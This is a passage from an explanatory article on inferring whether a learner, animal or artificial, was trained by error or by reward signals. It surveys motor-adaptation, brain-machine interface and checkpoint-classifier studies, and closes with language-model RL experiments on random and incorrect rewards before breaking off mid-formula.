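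Error doesn't always override reward when people receive both signals. Cashaback and colleagues contrast their result with experiments by Trommershäuser and colleagues, in which people saw where they touched a screen and still learned to aim at the spot that earned the most money. The areas that brought gains and losses there were visible and stayed in place, so people could work out where to aim and then use the error to get there. In the skewed task, the best place to aim was invisible, and people were probably unaware that they were correcting their aim.

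### Objective or form of feedback

The reward in these experiments was all or nothing, so it changed the learner's objective as well as the form of its feedback. If the reward in the cursor example were instead minus the squared error, following Barto and Dietterich's conversion of losses into rewards, a learner that received only this score would also end up at 5 mm. A learner that receives signed errors can also end up at the mode, depending on the loss it minimises. Cashaback and colleagues discuss the inverted Gaussian, a loss that rises steeply for small errors and flattens out for large ones. If it is narrow enough, all misses are about equally bad, so the learner does best at the mode.

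| Feedback | Objective | Best correction in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Signed error | Least squared error | 5 mm |
| Signed error | Least absolute error | 0 mm |
| Signed error | Least inverted Gaussian loss, 2 mm wide | 0 mm |
| Score | Most hits | 0 mm |
| Score | Highest average of minus squared error | 5 mm |

An auditor can therefore use the skewed task to identify what a learner optimises, but can identify the form of feedback only if they already know which objective was paired with which signal. In the human experiments, the researchers knew this because they had set up the feedback themselves.

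### Looking beyond the trained action

Experimenters can also use a task in which both signals favour the same action, then test what else people learned from it. Izawa and Shadmehr trained 27 people to reach straight ahead under the 8° rotation, then tested them on targets up to 30° to either side, with no cursor and no reward. The correction carried over less to these targets in the 18 people who had learned from reward alone than in the nine who had seen the cursor (p = 0.005).

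In a separate experiment, Izawa and Shadmehr asked people to point with their left hand to where they thought their right hand had just crossed the target area. After training, people who had seen the cursor pointed 8.8° further to the left than before, roughly the size of the rotation, while people who had learned from reward showed no significant change. The researchers propose that a sensory error changes the brain's forward model, its prediction of where a movement will take the hand, whereas a reward only changes which movement the brain selects. Among 11 people who saw the cursor only at the end of each reach, those whose correction spread more widely also tended to misjudge their hand's position by more. If this holds up in larger samples, the two measures together might show how much one person relied on each signal.

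Garibbo and colleagues found the same order in their simulated learners. On new targets, the one that learned from error did best, the one that learned from both error and reward came second, and the one that learned from reward did worst. However, the reward learner had also settled on a poorer policy for the training targets, and the researchers attribute its poor generalisation to this. Anyone comparing two artificial policies this way should first check that both perform equally well on the training task.

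Another common measure is the after-effect, the mistake that remains when the experimenter removes the perturbation. In *Explicit learning based on reward prediction error facilitates agile motor adaptations*, Kunavar, Cheng and colleagues (2023) rotated a cursor by 30° and gave three groups different feedback. One group saw the cursor throughout, another saw only where it ended up, and the third found out only whether the cursor had hit the target. Before each reach, a visual cue showed all three groups whether there would be a rotation and in which direction.

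All three groups learned to compensate for the rotation, and they all missed by similar amounts when it disappeared without warning. When the cue signalled that the rotation was gone, people who had seen the whole movement still made large errors, and the other two groups made smaller ones. In Kunavar and colleagues' results, the reaches of both these groups differed significantly from those before training (p = 0.008), although they write in their discussion that the two groups had no after-effect. When the direction of the rotation changed at random from one reach to the next, people who had seen the whole movement could not keep up, even with the cue, while the others switched easily.

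These results are hard to use as a test for error and reward because of the group that saw only the end point. Kunavar and colleagues count its feedback as a form of reward prediction error. But the mark showed which way the person had missed and by how much, so it was an error signal in the sense used for the dart throwers. Two groups thus learned from errors with a direction but had opposite results on the test. The after-effect seems to have measured whether people had recalibrated their movements without noticing or had consciously decided to aim somewhere else. A person deliberately aiming 30° to the left can stop as soon as they are cued to.

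### Two kinds of error and conscious strategy

In *Limb-related sensory prediction errors and task-related performance errors facilitate human sensorimotor learning*, Oza, Kumar and colleagues (2024) tried to separate these processes. They distinguish a sensory prediction error, in which the cursor doesn't go where the person expected, from a task performance error, in which the person misses the target. Because the two errors usually occur together, the researchers separated them by making the target jump during the trial and making the cursor travel in a fixed direction wherever the hand went.

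In the first experiment, the target jumped by 10° while the cursor kept heading for the old location. For one group the target also grew, so the cursor still hit it. For the other group the cursor missed. Early after training, the reaches of the group that had missed were still off by 14.0°, compared with 4.0° for the group that had hit. Oza and colleagues fitted two models. In one, misses cause unconscious learning of their own. In the other, misses only amplify learning from sensory errors. Both models fitted about equally well, with R² values of 0.90 and 0.89 for the group that missed, so the researchers needed new tasks in which the models predicted different behaviour.

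In the second experiment, people were told to ignore the jump and keep reaching for the original location. The cursor went where they expected but missed the target. If misses caused unconscious learning, people's reaches should have drifted despite the instruction. They did not change significantly, even with jumps of 20°. In the third experiment, the cursor travelled 30° away from where people were reaching, and for half of them the target jumped into its path. By the end, reaches had drifted by 9.5° in people whose cursor hit the target and by 8.1° in people whose cursor missed, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.548). This counted against the idea that misses amplify learning from sensory errors.

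The last experiment moved only the target and left the cursor accurate. People quickly aimed at the new location but took longer to start moving, a common sign of deliberate planning. Those who faced a 30° jump returned to normal almost immediately when told that the target would stop jumping. Oza and colleagues conclude that sensory errors drive unconscious recalibration, while missing the target prompts people to choose a new strategy. Other studies that varied the size of the miss from trial to trial have found that misses do affect recalibration. Oza and colleagues suggest that people may have disregarded the 30° jump because it was so large or so predictable.

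Conscious strategy confounds any attempt to infer the training signal from human behaviour. A person can form a theory about what the experimenter is doing whether they are told only "hit" or "miss" or shown a signed error. Two people given different signals may then behave alike because both used a strategy, or differently because only one did.

### Mirror reversal

Mirroring the visual feedback also makes error and reward call for different actions, because it reverses the apparent direction of the error. Suppose an experimenter reflects the display around the target, so that a dart that lands 2 cm to the right appears 2 cm to the left. If a learner always corrects a fifth of the error it sees, its misses would normally shrink from 2 cm to 1.6 cm and then 1.28 cm, but under the reflection it corrects in the wrong direction and they grow to 2.4 cm and then 2.88 cm. A score that depends only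 on the distance from the target is unaffected by the reflection, so a learner that uses only the score keeps improving.

The experimenter can also place the mirror so that a different action is best. A reward learner then loses its rewards at first but can recover by trying other actions, while a fixed correction still increases the misses.

Hadjiosif, Krakauer and Haith (2021) ran such a test on people in *Did We Get Sensorimotor Adaptation Wrong?*, and *What deep reinforcement learning tells us about human motor learning and vice-versa* reproduces their data. After people had become accurate, the mirror made their misses grow, as it would for a learner that follows the error it sees, but the growth then levelled off. Hadjiosif and colleagues interpret unconscious adaptation as a direct change to the policy rather than one made through a learned forward model.

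*What deep reinforcement learning tells us about human motor learning and vice-versa* also put four artificial learners through a simplified version of the task. If a is the action and ka is the resulting position relative to the target, the score is −(ka)² and the best action is 0. The mirror changes k to −k, which leaves the score of every action unchanged. Two of the learners, REINFORCE and an algorithm that learns to predict the score of each action, use only actions and scores, and both kept improving after the mirror reversal.

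The learner that got worse was one designed to imitate human learning from error. It follows the action gradient described earlier, taken at the outcome it observed. With k̂ as its estimate of k, this is

−2(ka) k̂ = −2 k k̂ a

Before the reversal, k and k̂ have the same sign, so the update moves a towards 0. Just after it, k has changed sign but k̂ hasn't, so the update moves a away from 0. The learner recovers once enough reversed outcomes have changed the sign of k̂ too.

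The fourth learner shows that passing the mirror test doesn't establish learning from reward. It was a model-based RL algorithm, which also estimates k̂ and passes the slope of the score back through it. But it takes that slope at the outcome its model predicts, k̂a, instead of the one it observed. Its update is therefore proportional to

−2(k̂a) k̂ = −2 k̂² a

The square is never negative, so the update never points away from 0, however the mirror changes k̂. In the simulation, this learner kept improving even though it was following a directional signal. Growing misses are good evidence that a learner uses the signed errors it observes. If the misses keep shrinking, the learner may be using a score or its own predictions.

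Recovering from a reversal doesn't show which signal shaped the policy either. *Learning course adjustments during arm movements with reversed sensitivity derivatives* tested people's ability to correct a reach when the target jumped and the effect of their movements was reversed. After training, individual movements often showed no sign of starting in the wrong direction. The paper explains this with a theory in which the brain uses sensory feedback to re-estimate how its actions affect the error, much like the simulated learner whose k̂ changed sign. The theory also explains why people adapt more easily to goggles that shift or magnify what they see than to goggles that reverse it. A shift leaves the direction of the right correction unchanged, so the old estimate still works.

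Strategy also complicates this test in people. *Indirect feedback hinders explicit sensorimotor adaptation* describes mirror reversal as a perturbation that people overcome mainly through explicit strategy. In its experiment with 121 participants, people adapted more slowly when they received the error as a number than when they saw it directly. Unconscious adaptation may also stop. *Implicit Visuomotor Adaptation Remains Limited after Several Days of Training* points out that errors under a mirror keep changing sign and that earlier studies found less learning from inconsistent errors. A person whose misses stop growing may therefore have found a strategy, stopped adapting or begun to learn from reward.

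The simulations that match human data are flexible enough to hide such differences. To reproduce the human curve, *What deep reinforcement learning tells us about human motor learning and vice-versa* had to slow the learning of k̂, limit the response to large errors and add a sense of arm position that didn't depend on vision. Garibbo and colleagues modelled another reversal task, in which healthy people did adapt and people with Parkinson's or Huntington's disease did poorly. Their simulation matched the healthy group when it learned only from reward, and the patients when error made up 70% of the signal. This fits the theory that these diseases impair learning from reward, but the researchers chose the 70% to match the data.

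### Running the tests on an artificial policy

An artificial learner is easier to test in some respects, because the experimenter can control everything it observes and repeat the test from the same starting point. The mirror simulations give a procedure for testing a policy that is still learning. The auditor lets the policy become accurate, then reflects the outcomes it observes, leaves the reward for each action unchanged and records the misses after every update. The first few updates matter most, since a learner that re-estimates its effect on the world will later recover. The auditor also has to check that the learner's updates use the observed outcome, because the mirror doesn't change the input of a learner that receives only scores.

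For the skewed test, the auditor first measures the policy's scatter, because the best correction for hits depends on it. The auditor then adds the shifts to the outcomes, computes the score from the shifted position and waits for the policy's average action to settle. Starting several runs from different corrections would show whether a run had settled on the best correction or got stuck at a worse one.

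Both tests have to use the learner's original training procedure. An auditor who has only the weights could run the tests with a new training loop, but the results would reflect the new loop's update rule rather than the one that shaped the policy.

A frozen policy, one whose weights no longer change, won't adapt to new shifts or to a mirror. If it steers by what it sees during a movement, a mirror will send it the wrong way whichever signal trained it, because it uses the reversed view to act and not to learn. The auditor can still look for skewed noise in its training conditions. Suppose a robot learned to throw in a hall where a fan it couldn't sense was usually off but sometimes blew hard to the left. If the robot now aims slightly to the right in still air, it is correcting for the average drift. If it aims straight at the target, it is probably maximising hits or minimising absolute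 error. This test requires knowing how often the fan ran, which may be hard to find out without training records.

Actions can be averaged only when they lie on a scale. Three different answers from a language model to the same question, for example, have no mean. In this case, a model trained on error would give each answer about as often as it appears in the targets, while one trained on reward would converge on the most rewarded answer.

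Generalisation is simpler to test on a frozen policy, since the auditor only has to present situations that it didn't train on. But how far a correction generalises also depends on the network's architecture and training data, so the result means little without matched models. The human test of felt hand position has a counterpart only in systems with a forward model, where the auditor could compare the forward model's predictions before and after training. After-effects are less useful because a network that has stored a correction in its weights will keep applying it when the perturbation disappears without a cue, whether it learned the correction from error or from reward.

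Some policies can adapt even when their weights are frozen, because they keep a record of recent outcomes. In language models, this record is the text of the conversation. If such a policy moves towards the mean or the mode over a series of attempts, it is using a way of learning that it acquired in training. That way of learning may use signed errors even if the policy's weights were trained only with reward.

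## Inferring the signal from changes during learning

Two learners can reach the same behaviour through different changes along the way. Recordings of a network's activity during learning, or saved checkpoints of its weights, may therefore reveal which signal trained it even when its final behaviour doesn't. Neuroscientists have done much of the work on this because they can record an animal as it learns but can't look up its learning rule. Some of their methods also work on artificial networks, but the most direct one relies on an imperfection that most artificial networks don't have.

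### Two routes to the same cursor movement

In a brain-machine interface, a computer uses a set of weights, called the decoder, to turn the activity of recorded neurons into the movement of a cursor. The experimenter chooses the decoder and so knows exactly how far each neuron moves the cursor, but the animal doesn't. *Distinguishing Learning Rules with Brain Machine Interfaces* (Portes, Schmid and Murray) uses this difference. A learner that corrects errors needs some estimate of the decoder to work out which neurons should change, while a learner that relies on reward doesn't. The estimate is bound to be imperfect if the experimenter has just switched decoders.

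Suppose two neurons have activities h₁ and h₂, and the cursor's position in millimetres is 2h₁ + h₂, so the decoder is (2, 1). The cursor has to move 10 mm to the right. The error learner estimates the decoder as M = (1, 2) and sends the error back through M, so the second neuron's activity changes twice as much as the first's. When the activities have risen by 2.5 and 5, the cursor has moved 2 × 2.5 + 5 = 10 mm and the error is zero.

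The reward learner adds small random noise, ξ₁ and ξ₂, to the two neurons and reinforces whatever noise came with a better score. If the score is minus the squared distance from the target and the cursor is ε short, the noise changes the score by about 2ε(2ξ₁ + ξ₂). Multiplying this change by ξ₁ and averaging over many trials gives 4εσ², where σ² is the variance of the noise. Multiplying by ξ₂ instead gives 2εσ². The first neuron therefore changes twice as much as the second, which matches the true decoder, even though the learner's only information about the decoder comes from the scores. The cursor reaches the target when the neurons have risen by 4 and 2.

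The cursor would move the same 10 mm in both cases, but neural activity would drift along M in the error learner and along the decoder in the reward learner.

### Measuring the drift

Portes and colleagues simulated this with a recurrent network, in which the units feed into one another and activity at one moment affects the next. It had 50 units and moved a cursor to one of four targets. Only the recurrent weights could change. For the weight Wᵢⱼ from unit j to unit i, the error learner's update after each trial was

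ΔWᵢⱼ = η Σ (Mε)ᵢ pᵢⱼ

and the reward learner's was

ΔWᵢⱼ = η Σ (R − R̄) qᵢⱼ

Both sums run over the time steps of the trial, and η is the step size. In the error rule, ε is the two-dimensional gap between target and cursor, M converts it into one number for each unit, and pᵢⱼ is a fading record of how strongly unit j could recently have influenced unit i. In the reward rule, R is the score −|ε|², R̄ is its running average, and qᵢⱼ is a record similar to pᵢⱼ, but with each entry multiplied by the noise in unit i. Because the score is the negative squared error, both learners have the same objective and differ only in the feedback they receive.

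The researchers first trained the network on one decoder, then switched to another and made two identical copies of the network. One copy learned the new decoder from errors over 1,500 trials, and the other from rewards over 15,000.

A change in recurrent weights alters the whole course of a trial, so comparing average activity before and after learning would be hard to interpret. Portes and colleagues instead track the flow field, which gives the next step that activity will take from any state h. They estimate it by finding the matrix A that best predicts each state from the one before, using 500 trials before learning (A₁) and 500 trials after it (A₂). The observed change in the flow field is

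O(h) = (A₂ − A₁) h

The predicted change is P(h) = D h, where D is the weight change that a rule would favour, calculated from trials in the middle of learning. For the error rule, Dᵢⱼ is the sum of (Mε)ᵢ hⱼ. For the reward rule, M gives way to Bᵀ, which sends the error back through the true decoder B. The flow-field change correlation is then the average, over observed states, of

O(h) · P(h) / (|O(h)| |P(h)|)

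This is the cosine of the angle between the observed and predicted changes. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The researchers calculate it once for each rule and choose the rule with the higher value. In the two-neuron example, an observed change of (4, 2) has a cosine of 1 with the decoder and 0.8 with M, which suggests a reward signal. The step size doesn't matter because the cosine depends only on direction, and the calculation doesn't require knowing the recurrent weights.

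In the simulations, the comparison identified the correct rule as long as M and the decoder were different enough. This also held when the network controlled the cursor's velocity instead of its position, and when the decoder read only some of a network's 200 units.

An experimenter would not normally know M, so Portes and colleagues estimated it from the network's activity under the old decoder. They reduced that activity to its main patterns and fitted these to the cursor's movements. The estimate was good enough to identify error learning unless the old and new decoders were very similar. In that case, an estimate that suits the old decoder is also nearly right for the new one, which leaves little bias to detect.

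### When the drift misleads

The two rules predict the same drift if M matches the decoder, and an M that starts out wrong can improve during learning. In one simulation, the error learner refined M by correlating its noise with the cursor's movements. The method identified error learning early, when the similarity between M and the decoder was still near 0.5, but not later. An experimenter should therefore analyse short periods of learning separately, starting with the earliest.

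Visual feedback can cause a different mistake. Animals see the cursor as they move it, which changes neural activity within a trial even if nothing is learned. Portes and colleagues fed the cursor's position back into the network through weights proportional to M. They could still identify error learners across a wide range of feedback strengths, but they mistook reward learners for error learners when the feedback was strong, probably because feedback arriving along M dominated the network's activity.

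Noise matters because a reward learner can only discover changes that it tries. If the noise varies more in some directions than others, with covariance Σ, the average reward update follows ΣBᵀε instead of Bᵀε. Suppose the noise in the two-neuron example lay entirely along (1, 2). A reward learner could then change its activity only along (1, 2), which is also the direction of M, so the two rules would predict the same direction of change. In the simulations, error learners could not be identified reliably when the noise was very low-dimensional. Reward learners still could, but the researchers had chosen their noise to include the directions the decoder reads. A reward learner with noise only in the second neuron of the example would drift along (0, 1), which has a cosine of 0.89 with M and 0.45 with the decoder. An observer who assumed equal noise in both neurons would mistake it for an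 error learner.

All these results come from simulations. Portes and colleagues expect that real data may require long recordings from large populations of neurons, and they note that several kinds of learning could happen at once in different parts of the brain.

The main obstacle in artificial networks is that backpropagation is exact, so M equals Bᵀ and the error learner has no bias to detect. The method detects differences in how learning rules bias credit assignment, so it can identify the training signal only where error and reward lead to different biases, or where only one leads to a bias. Networks trained by error and by reward may still differ in other ways. *Emergence of hybrid computational dynamics through reinforcement learning* (2025) finds rhythmic activity more often in recurrent networks trained by reward.

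Under exact backpropagation, error and reward updates still differ in how much they scatter. In the simulations, a single error update pointed roughly in the predicted direction, while reward updates scattered widely and matched their prediction only after averaging over trials. But large training batches average out much of this scatter before the weights change, and small batches of demonstrations add scatter of their own.

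### Training a classifier to recognise the rule

No general theory predicts what traces a learning rule leaves in a large network. *Summary statistics of learning link changing neural representations to behavior* (2025) explains that the statistics that best describe learning depend on both the architecture and the learning rule, and that theorists are just beginning to identify them. The alternative is to train many networks with known rules and then train a classifier to detect the traces.

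Nayebi, Srivastava and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Learning Rules From Neural Network Observables*, did this with 1,056 networks. They varied the architecture, the batch size, the order of the data and the task, which was to recognise images or spoken words or to learn from images without labels. The networks used one of four rules:

| Rule | How it changes the weights |
|---|---|
| Gradient descent with momentum | Follows the exact gradient, smoothed over recent steps |
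| Adam | Follows the exact gradient, with the step rescaled for each weight |
| Feedback alignment | Sends the error back through random weights |
| Information alignment | Sends the error back through separate weights that learn by a local rule |

The researchers saved 21 checkpoints, one before training and one after every five passes through the data. For each layer, they calculated summary statistics, such as the median weight or the overall size of the activity, and gave the classifiers the history of these numbers. Guessing would have been right 25% of the time. The best classifier was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, and it hardly ever confused one rule with another. It did about equally well with statistics of the weights, the activity, or how each layer's output responds to its input. The classifiers confused Adam with momentum more often than they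 confused the two alignment rules with each other.

The random forest lost little accuracy on architectures it had never seen. It did worse on some unfamiliar tasks, particularly when it had to generalise from networks trained with labels to networks trained without them. It could also distinguish momentum from information alignment in networks that classified images about equally well, so differences in final performance did not explain its success.

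The timing of the checkpoints mattered more than their number. A few checkpoints spread across training worked better than the same number close together, and a classifier trained on one third of the learning period did poorly on the others. Nayebi and colleagues also imitated the limits of neuroscience by adding noise and hiding most of the units. Under these conditions, activity was more informative than weights, and several hundred units seemed enough to distinguish the two alignment rules. An auditor with a network's files can read every weight exactly, so noise is less of a concern than having checkpoints from only one stage of training.

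However, this experiment did not test whether a classifier can tell error from reward. All four rules start from the gradient of a loss at the output and differ in how they send it back through the network or how large a step they take. Nayebi and colleagues deliberately left out node perturbation, the kind of rule Portes and colleagues used for their reward learner, because it learns too slowly in deep networks. Language-model researchers have come closer by comparing how many weights SFT and RL change, though they usually compare models before and after training rather than during it.

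An auditor could build a classifier to distinguish error signals from reward signals, but would first have to train many models with each. The classifier might also learn to recognise some other difference between the models, such as their learning rates. In Nayebi and colleagues' experiment, Adam and feedback alignment shared a lower base learning rate than momentum and information alignment. If the auditor trained the RL models with lower learning rates than the SFT models, the classifier could separate them by step size and would then fail on an SFT model that took small steps.

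### Fitting learning rules to choices

The signal can sometimes be inferred without recordings from inside the learner. In *Inferring learning rules from animal decision-making* (2020), Ashwood, Roy and colleagues used only animals' choices. They analysed 78,000 trials from 13 mice that were learning to report whether a striped pattern was on the left or right of a screen. The mice answered by turning a wheel and received water when they were correct.

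Their model describes the mouse's policy on each trial with two weights, one for its general preference for a side and one for its sensitivity to the pattern. If x contains a constant 1 and the strength of the pattern, the probability of choosing right is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−w·x))

The weights w change from one trial to the next by a learning step plus random noise. The researchers use a candidate learning rule for the learning step, then search for the weights, learning rates and noise levels that best explain the choices. To measure how much of the weight changes a rule explains, they project each change onto the direction the rule prescribes and calculate what fraction of the change's squared length lies in that direction.

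Plain REINFORCE, with one learning rate and no baseline, accounted for an average of 30% of the mice's policy updates. When the researchers gave each weight its own learning rate and baseline, the figure rose to 92%. They found a similar improvement in 19 rats learning to compare the loudness of two tones.

These percentages are not the probability that an animal uses the rule. When Ashwood and colleagues simulated a mouse that learned by REINFORCE with added noise, the rule accounted for 53% of its updates. They also show that separating learning from noise depends heavily on choosing the right rule.

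The fitted baselines are odd, too. A baseline in REINFORCE usually represents expected reward, which in this task lies between 0 and 1, but many of the fitted values were negative or greater than 1. With a baseline of −0.5, a mouse that chose wrongly and got nothing would still have a positive r − b, and would become more likely to make the same mistake again. Written out, the update is

α(r − b) ∇ log π = αr ∇ log π − αb ∇ log π

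and the last term doesn't contain the reward. If b is negative, this term makes the animal repeat its last choice, and if b is positive, it makes the animal switch. Some of the increase from 30% to 92% may therefore reflect habits of repeating or alternating choices. Ashwood and colleagues acknowledge that their model doesn't otherwise represent an animal's dependence on its past choices, which is known to affect such decisions.

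They also tried a "reward-agnostic" rule, in which the update depends on the correct answer and not on what the mouse chose. This is the same as the error rule for Williams's two-output unit, so comparing it with REINFORCE compares learning from error with learning from reward. Suppose the correct choice is the right side, and the mouse chooses it with probability 0.2. The table gives the change in each weight as a multiple of αx.

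| Rule | If the mouse chose right | If the mouse chose left |
|---|---|---|
| Error | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Reward, no baseline | 0.8 | 0 |
| Reward, baseline of 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

A reward learner's update depends on the action it took, whereas an error learner's does not. REINFORCE with baselines was the best fit for more of the mice, although the best-fitting rule varied considerably between animals. Its flexible baselines may have helped, even though the comparison penalised models for extra parameters. A mouse could also have used both signals, since in a task with two choices, a missed reward reveals which answer was correct.

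The same comparison would be informative for an artificial policy if an auditor had its sampled answers and its weights after every update. If replaying a training step with different sampled answers produced the same update, the policy's own answers couldn't have determined what it learned.

### Recording the teaching signal

A more direct approach is to look for the signal that determines how each neuron changes. Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025) took this approach in *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, a preprint of a paper that *Nature* published in February 2026. They trained six mice to rotate a striped pattern on a screen by controlling eight or ten of their own neurons. The researchers split these neurons at random into two equal sets. Activity in one set, P+, turned the pattern towards its target angle, and activity in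 the other, P−, turned it away. A mouse that reached the target within 28 seconds received sugar water.

The mice improved over 14 days, mainly by reducing activity in the P− neurons. Meanwhile, Francioni and colleagues recorded activity near each neuron's cell body and in its dendrites, the branches that receive input. The two usually become active together, so they fitted a line relating the sizes of the two signals and measured how far each dendritic signal fell above or below it. This difference captured dendritic activity that the cell body's activity did not account for.

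When the pattern was getting closer to the target, the dendritic signal was relatively strong in P+ neurons and relatively weak in P− neurons. When the pattern was moving away, the relation reversed. This happened in all six mice. A single signal that acted equally on all neurons would have strengthened or weakened both sets together. A classifier using the dendritic differences across the recorded neurons could also tell successful from unsuccessful trials with 57% accuracy in the two seconds before the outcome, and rewarded from unrewarded trials with 63% accuracy just after it.

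In another group of mice, the researchers used light to activate inhibitory neurons that suppress dendrites. The opposed signals disappeared and the mice failed to learn the task. The neurons whose dendrites were suppressed were also active less often, although the researchers recalibrated the display with the light on to allow for this. This supports the view that dendritic activity is necessary for this kind of learning, but blocking it should impair learning whether it carries information about errors or rewards.

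The McGovern Institute's *Neurons receive precisely tailored teaching signals as we learn* compares the finding with backpropagation. Mark Harnett, who led the research, contrasts neuron-specific signals with dopamine and similar chemicals, which the brain broadcasts to large groups of neurons at once. The contrast is in how the brain delivers the signal and doesn't settle whether the signal began as an error or a reward.

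A broadcast reward can produce opposed changes if each neuron combines it with a record of its own random variation, as the units in Williams's network do. For example, suppose one P+ neuron and one P− neuron control the pattern, so that its angle is h₊ − h₋, and the score is again minus the squared error. If both neurons multiply the same score by their own recent noise, the product averages 2εσ² for the P+ neuron and −2εσ² for the P− neuron. If the brain does this multiplication in the dendrites or upstream of them, a recording from the dendrites could show opposed signals that came from reward.

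The task makes error and reward signals hard to separate. The target was at one end of the pattern's range, so the mouse could only fall short, and knowing the size of the error was enough to know its direction. The dendritic signals also followed whether the error was growing or shrinking rather than the error itself, and a learner could get that information by comparing successive scores. Placing the target in the middle of the range would help, because overshooting and undershooting by the same amount would give the same score but require opposite corrections.

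Francioni and colleagues leave the origin of the signals open. They consider input from higher brain areas, local circuits and chemicals such as dopamine. They also say the signals might be part of the brain's ongoing computation rather than instructions for changing synapses. An error-based explanation is possible. *Cellular and subcellular specialization enables biology-constrained deep learning* presents a network model in which each dendrite computes an error by subtracting local inhibition from an excitatory target signal from higher areas.

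Other recordings also fit both explanations. *Spontaneous brain-wide rotational dynamics constrain cue-evoked behavior* (2026) follows mice over 15 days of a task and finds that learning strengthens a drift in brain activity after a cue. The researchers trained an artificial network on the problem by backpropagation, but the mice presumably received only occasional rewards. They therefore built a second, minimal model to show how reward alone could produce the drift. In this model, activity sometimes moves in the right direction by itself, and reward strengthens that movement.

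### Checkpoints of an artificial policy

An auditor with checkpoints of a language model can adapt the method of Portes and colleagues. The auditor calculates the updates that candidate demonstrations and a candidate reward would each cause at one checkpoint, then checks which is closer to the actual change in weights between that checkpoint and the next. Since both calculations use exact backpropagation, the updates differ mainly in which answers they make more likely. If the demonstrations are the model's own correct answers, the two updates can point in the same direction, as the theory of filtered data showed. The comparison is therefore more useful for identifying where the training answers came from than for identifying the form of the feedback.

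The pace of learning may give further evidence. If the two-output unit from the earlier example has an input of 1 and is correct with probability p, its log-odds of success, log[p/(1 − p)], change by α(1 − p) per step under the error rule and by an average of αp(1 − p) under the reward rule. With a step size of 0.1, the error learner takes about 56 steps to go from 1% to 50% correct and about 1,030 more to reach 99%. The reward learner takes about 1,080 steps for each of these stages, so its learning curve stays flat for a long time before it rises.

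An auditor could look for this difference by comparing early checkpoints across many prompts. Under the error rule, the log-odds of a correct answer should rise about twice as fast on a prompt the model answers correctly 1% of the time as on one it answers correctly half the time. Under the reward rule, they should rise about 25 times more slowly on the 1% prompt. These predictions come from formulas for a very simple learner, so they would need testing on matched models before anyone relied on them.

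Several common features of training would weaken the pattern. GRPO commonly divides the scores for each question by their spread, which reduces the factor of 25 to about 5. A language model also uses the same weights for every prompt, so practice on easy questions can improve answers to hard ones. SFT on the model's own pooled correct answers slows learning on hard prompts much as RL does. The auditor also needs checkpoints from before the model masters the hard prompts, because a model that answers nearly everything correctly has little left to learn under either rule.

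## Language models trained with the signal altered or removed

An auditor who has only checkpoints and the finished policy can only compare explanations after the fact, but someone who controls the training can test the cause directly by changing the signal and repeating the run. If the dart thrower's coach starts tossing a coin to decide between "hit" and "miss" and the thrower still improves, the coach's reports can't be the reason for the improvement. If the coach swaps the two words, a thrower who learns from them should get worse.

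When a coin toss decides the reward, every answer has the same expected reward. In theory, like a baseline, this reward adds nothing to the average REINFORCE update. Individual updates still change the weights and make the policy drift randomly, but they don't favor any answer on average. A constant reward provides no signal, so GRPO without a KL penalty leaves the weights unchanged.

Replacing SFT with RL is a much less precise experiment because it usually changes at least five things at once. A score replaces the target, and the model trains on its own answers instead of somebody else's. The data now includes wrong answers, which training makes less likely. RL often adds a KL penalty, and the two methods rarely make the same number of updates. If the RL model forgets less or solves more problems, any of these changes could be the cause. The control runs in this table would help separate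 them.

| Control run | Compare it with | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|---|
| RL with random or inverted rewards | RL with correct rewards | The information in the score |
| RL that ignores wrong answers | RL with correct rewards | Negative examples |
| SFT on a fixed set of the model's own correct answers | RL that ignores wrong answers | Fresh answers after each update |
| SFT on somebody else's correct answers | SFT on the model's own correct answers | Who wrote the answers |
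| On-policy distillation | RL on the same prompts | A target in place of a score |
| RL without a KL penalty | RL with a KL penalty | The penalty |
| SFT checkpoints from several stages | RL checkpoints with the same accuracy | The number of updates |

The comparison with distillation is the most confounded, because the teacher adds its own knowledge as well as a different form of feedback. As shown earlier, RL that ignores wrong answers is equivalent to SFT on correct answers newly sampled from the model, so it counts as both methods.

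### Random and incorrect rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model specialised for mathematics, with GRPO, varying only the rule that assigned the reward. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The table gives the change after 300 steps.

| Reward | What earned it | Change in accuracy (points) |
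|---|---|---|
| Correct | The right answer | +29.1 |
| Majority vote | The most common of 64 answers from the untrained model | +27.1 |
| Incorrect | The most common answer, on questions where it was wrong | +24.1 |
| Random | A coin toss | +21.4 |
| Format | Any final answer in a box | +13.8 |

Random rewards produced almost three quarters as much improvement as the correct rewards in the first row, so a researcher who ran only that row would probably have credited the whole improvement to correct feedback. Among other model families, OLMo2 models stayed roughly flat under the spurious rewards and gained substantially only from correct ones, while Llama models mostly gained little or got worse. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) repeated part of the experiment in *Reasoning or Memorization?* and also found that random rewards helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B but not Llama3.1-8B-Instruct.

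Shao and colleagues traced part of the gain to a habit they call code reasoning. Before RL, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output itself. It was right in 60.9% of the answers with code and 28.0% of those without. After training with random rewards, the share of answers with code reached 95.6%. If accuracy within each kind of answer had stayed the same, writing code every time would have raised overall accuracy to 60.9%, and that rise is only about half of the gain. So code must have helped more than this on the questions the model had previously answered without it, or something else must have improved too.

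To test whether code was a cause, Shao and colleagues forced every answer to begin by saying that the model would use Python. Accuracy rose to 64.4% without any training, but the same opening cut the accuracy of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%. In another test, they rewarded only answers that contained no Python. The format reward then no longer helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but the incorrect and correct rewards still helped it on MATH-500. Code reasoning therefore explains only some of the gains from spurious rewards.

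The incorrect reward could also encourage useful behavior. Shao and colleagues point out that many of the wrong labels were close to the right answer, so a model that matched them had often reasoned well until a late mistake. To earn the reward, the model had to finish its reasoning and state an answer that the checker could read.

### How a coin toss can favour some answers

Neither of these explanations applies to random rewards, which should have no average effect under REINFORCE. But GRPO differs from REINFORCE in one relevant way. It often makes several updates from the same batch of answers, and to keep them small it limits how far each token's probability can move. Let ρ be the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer, and let A be the answer's score relative to its group. GRPO maximises

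min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A)

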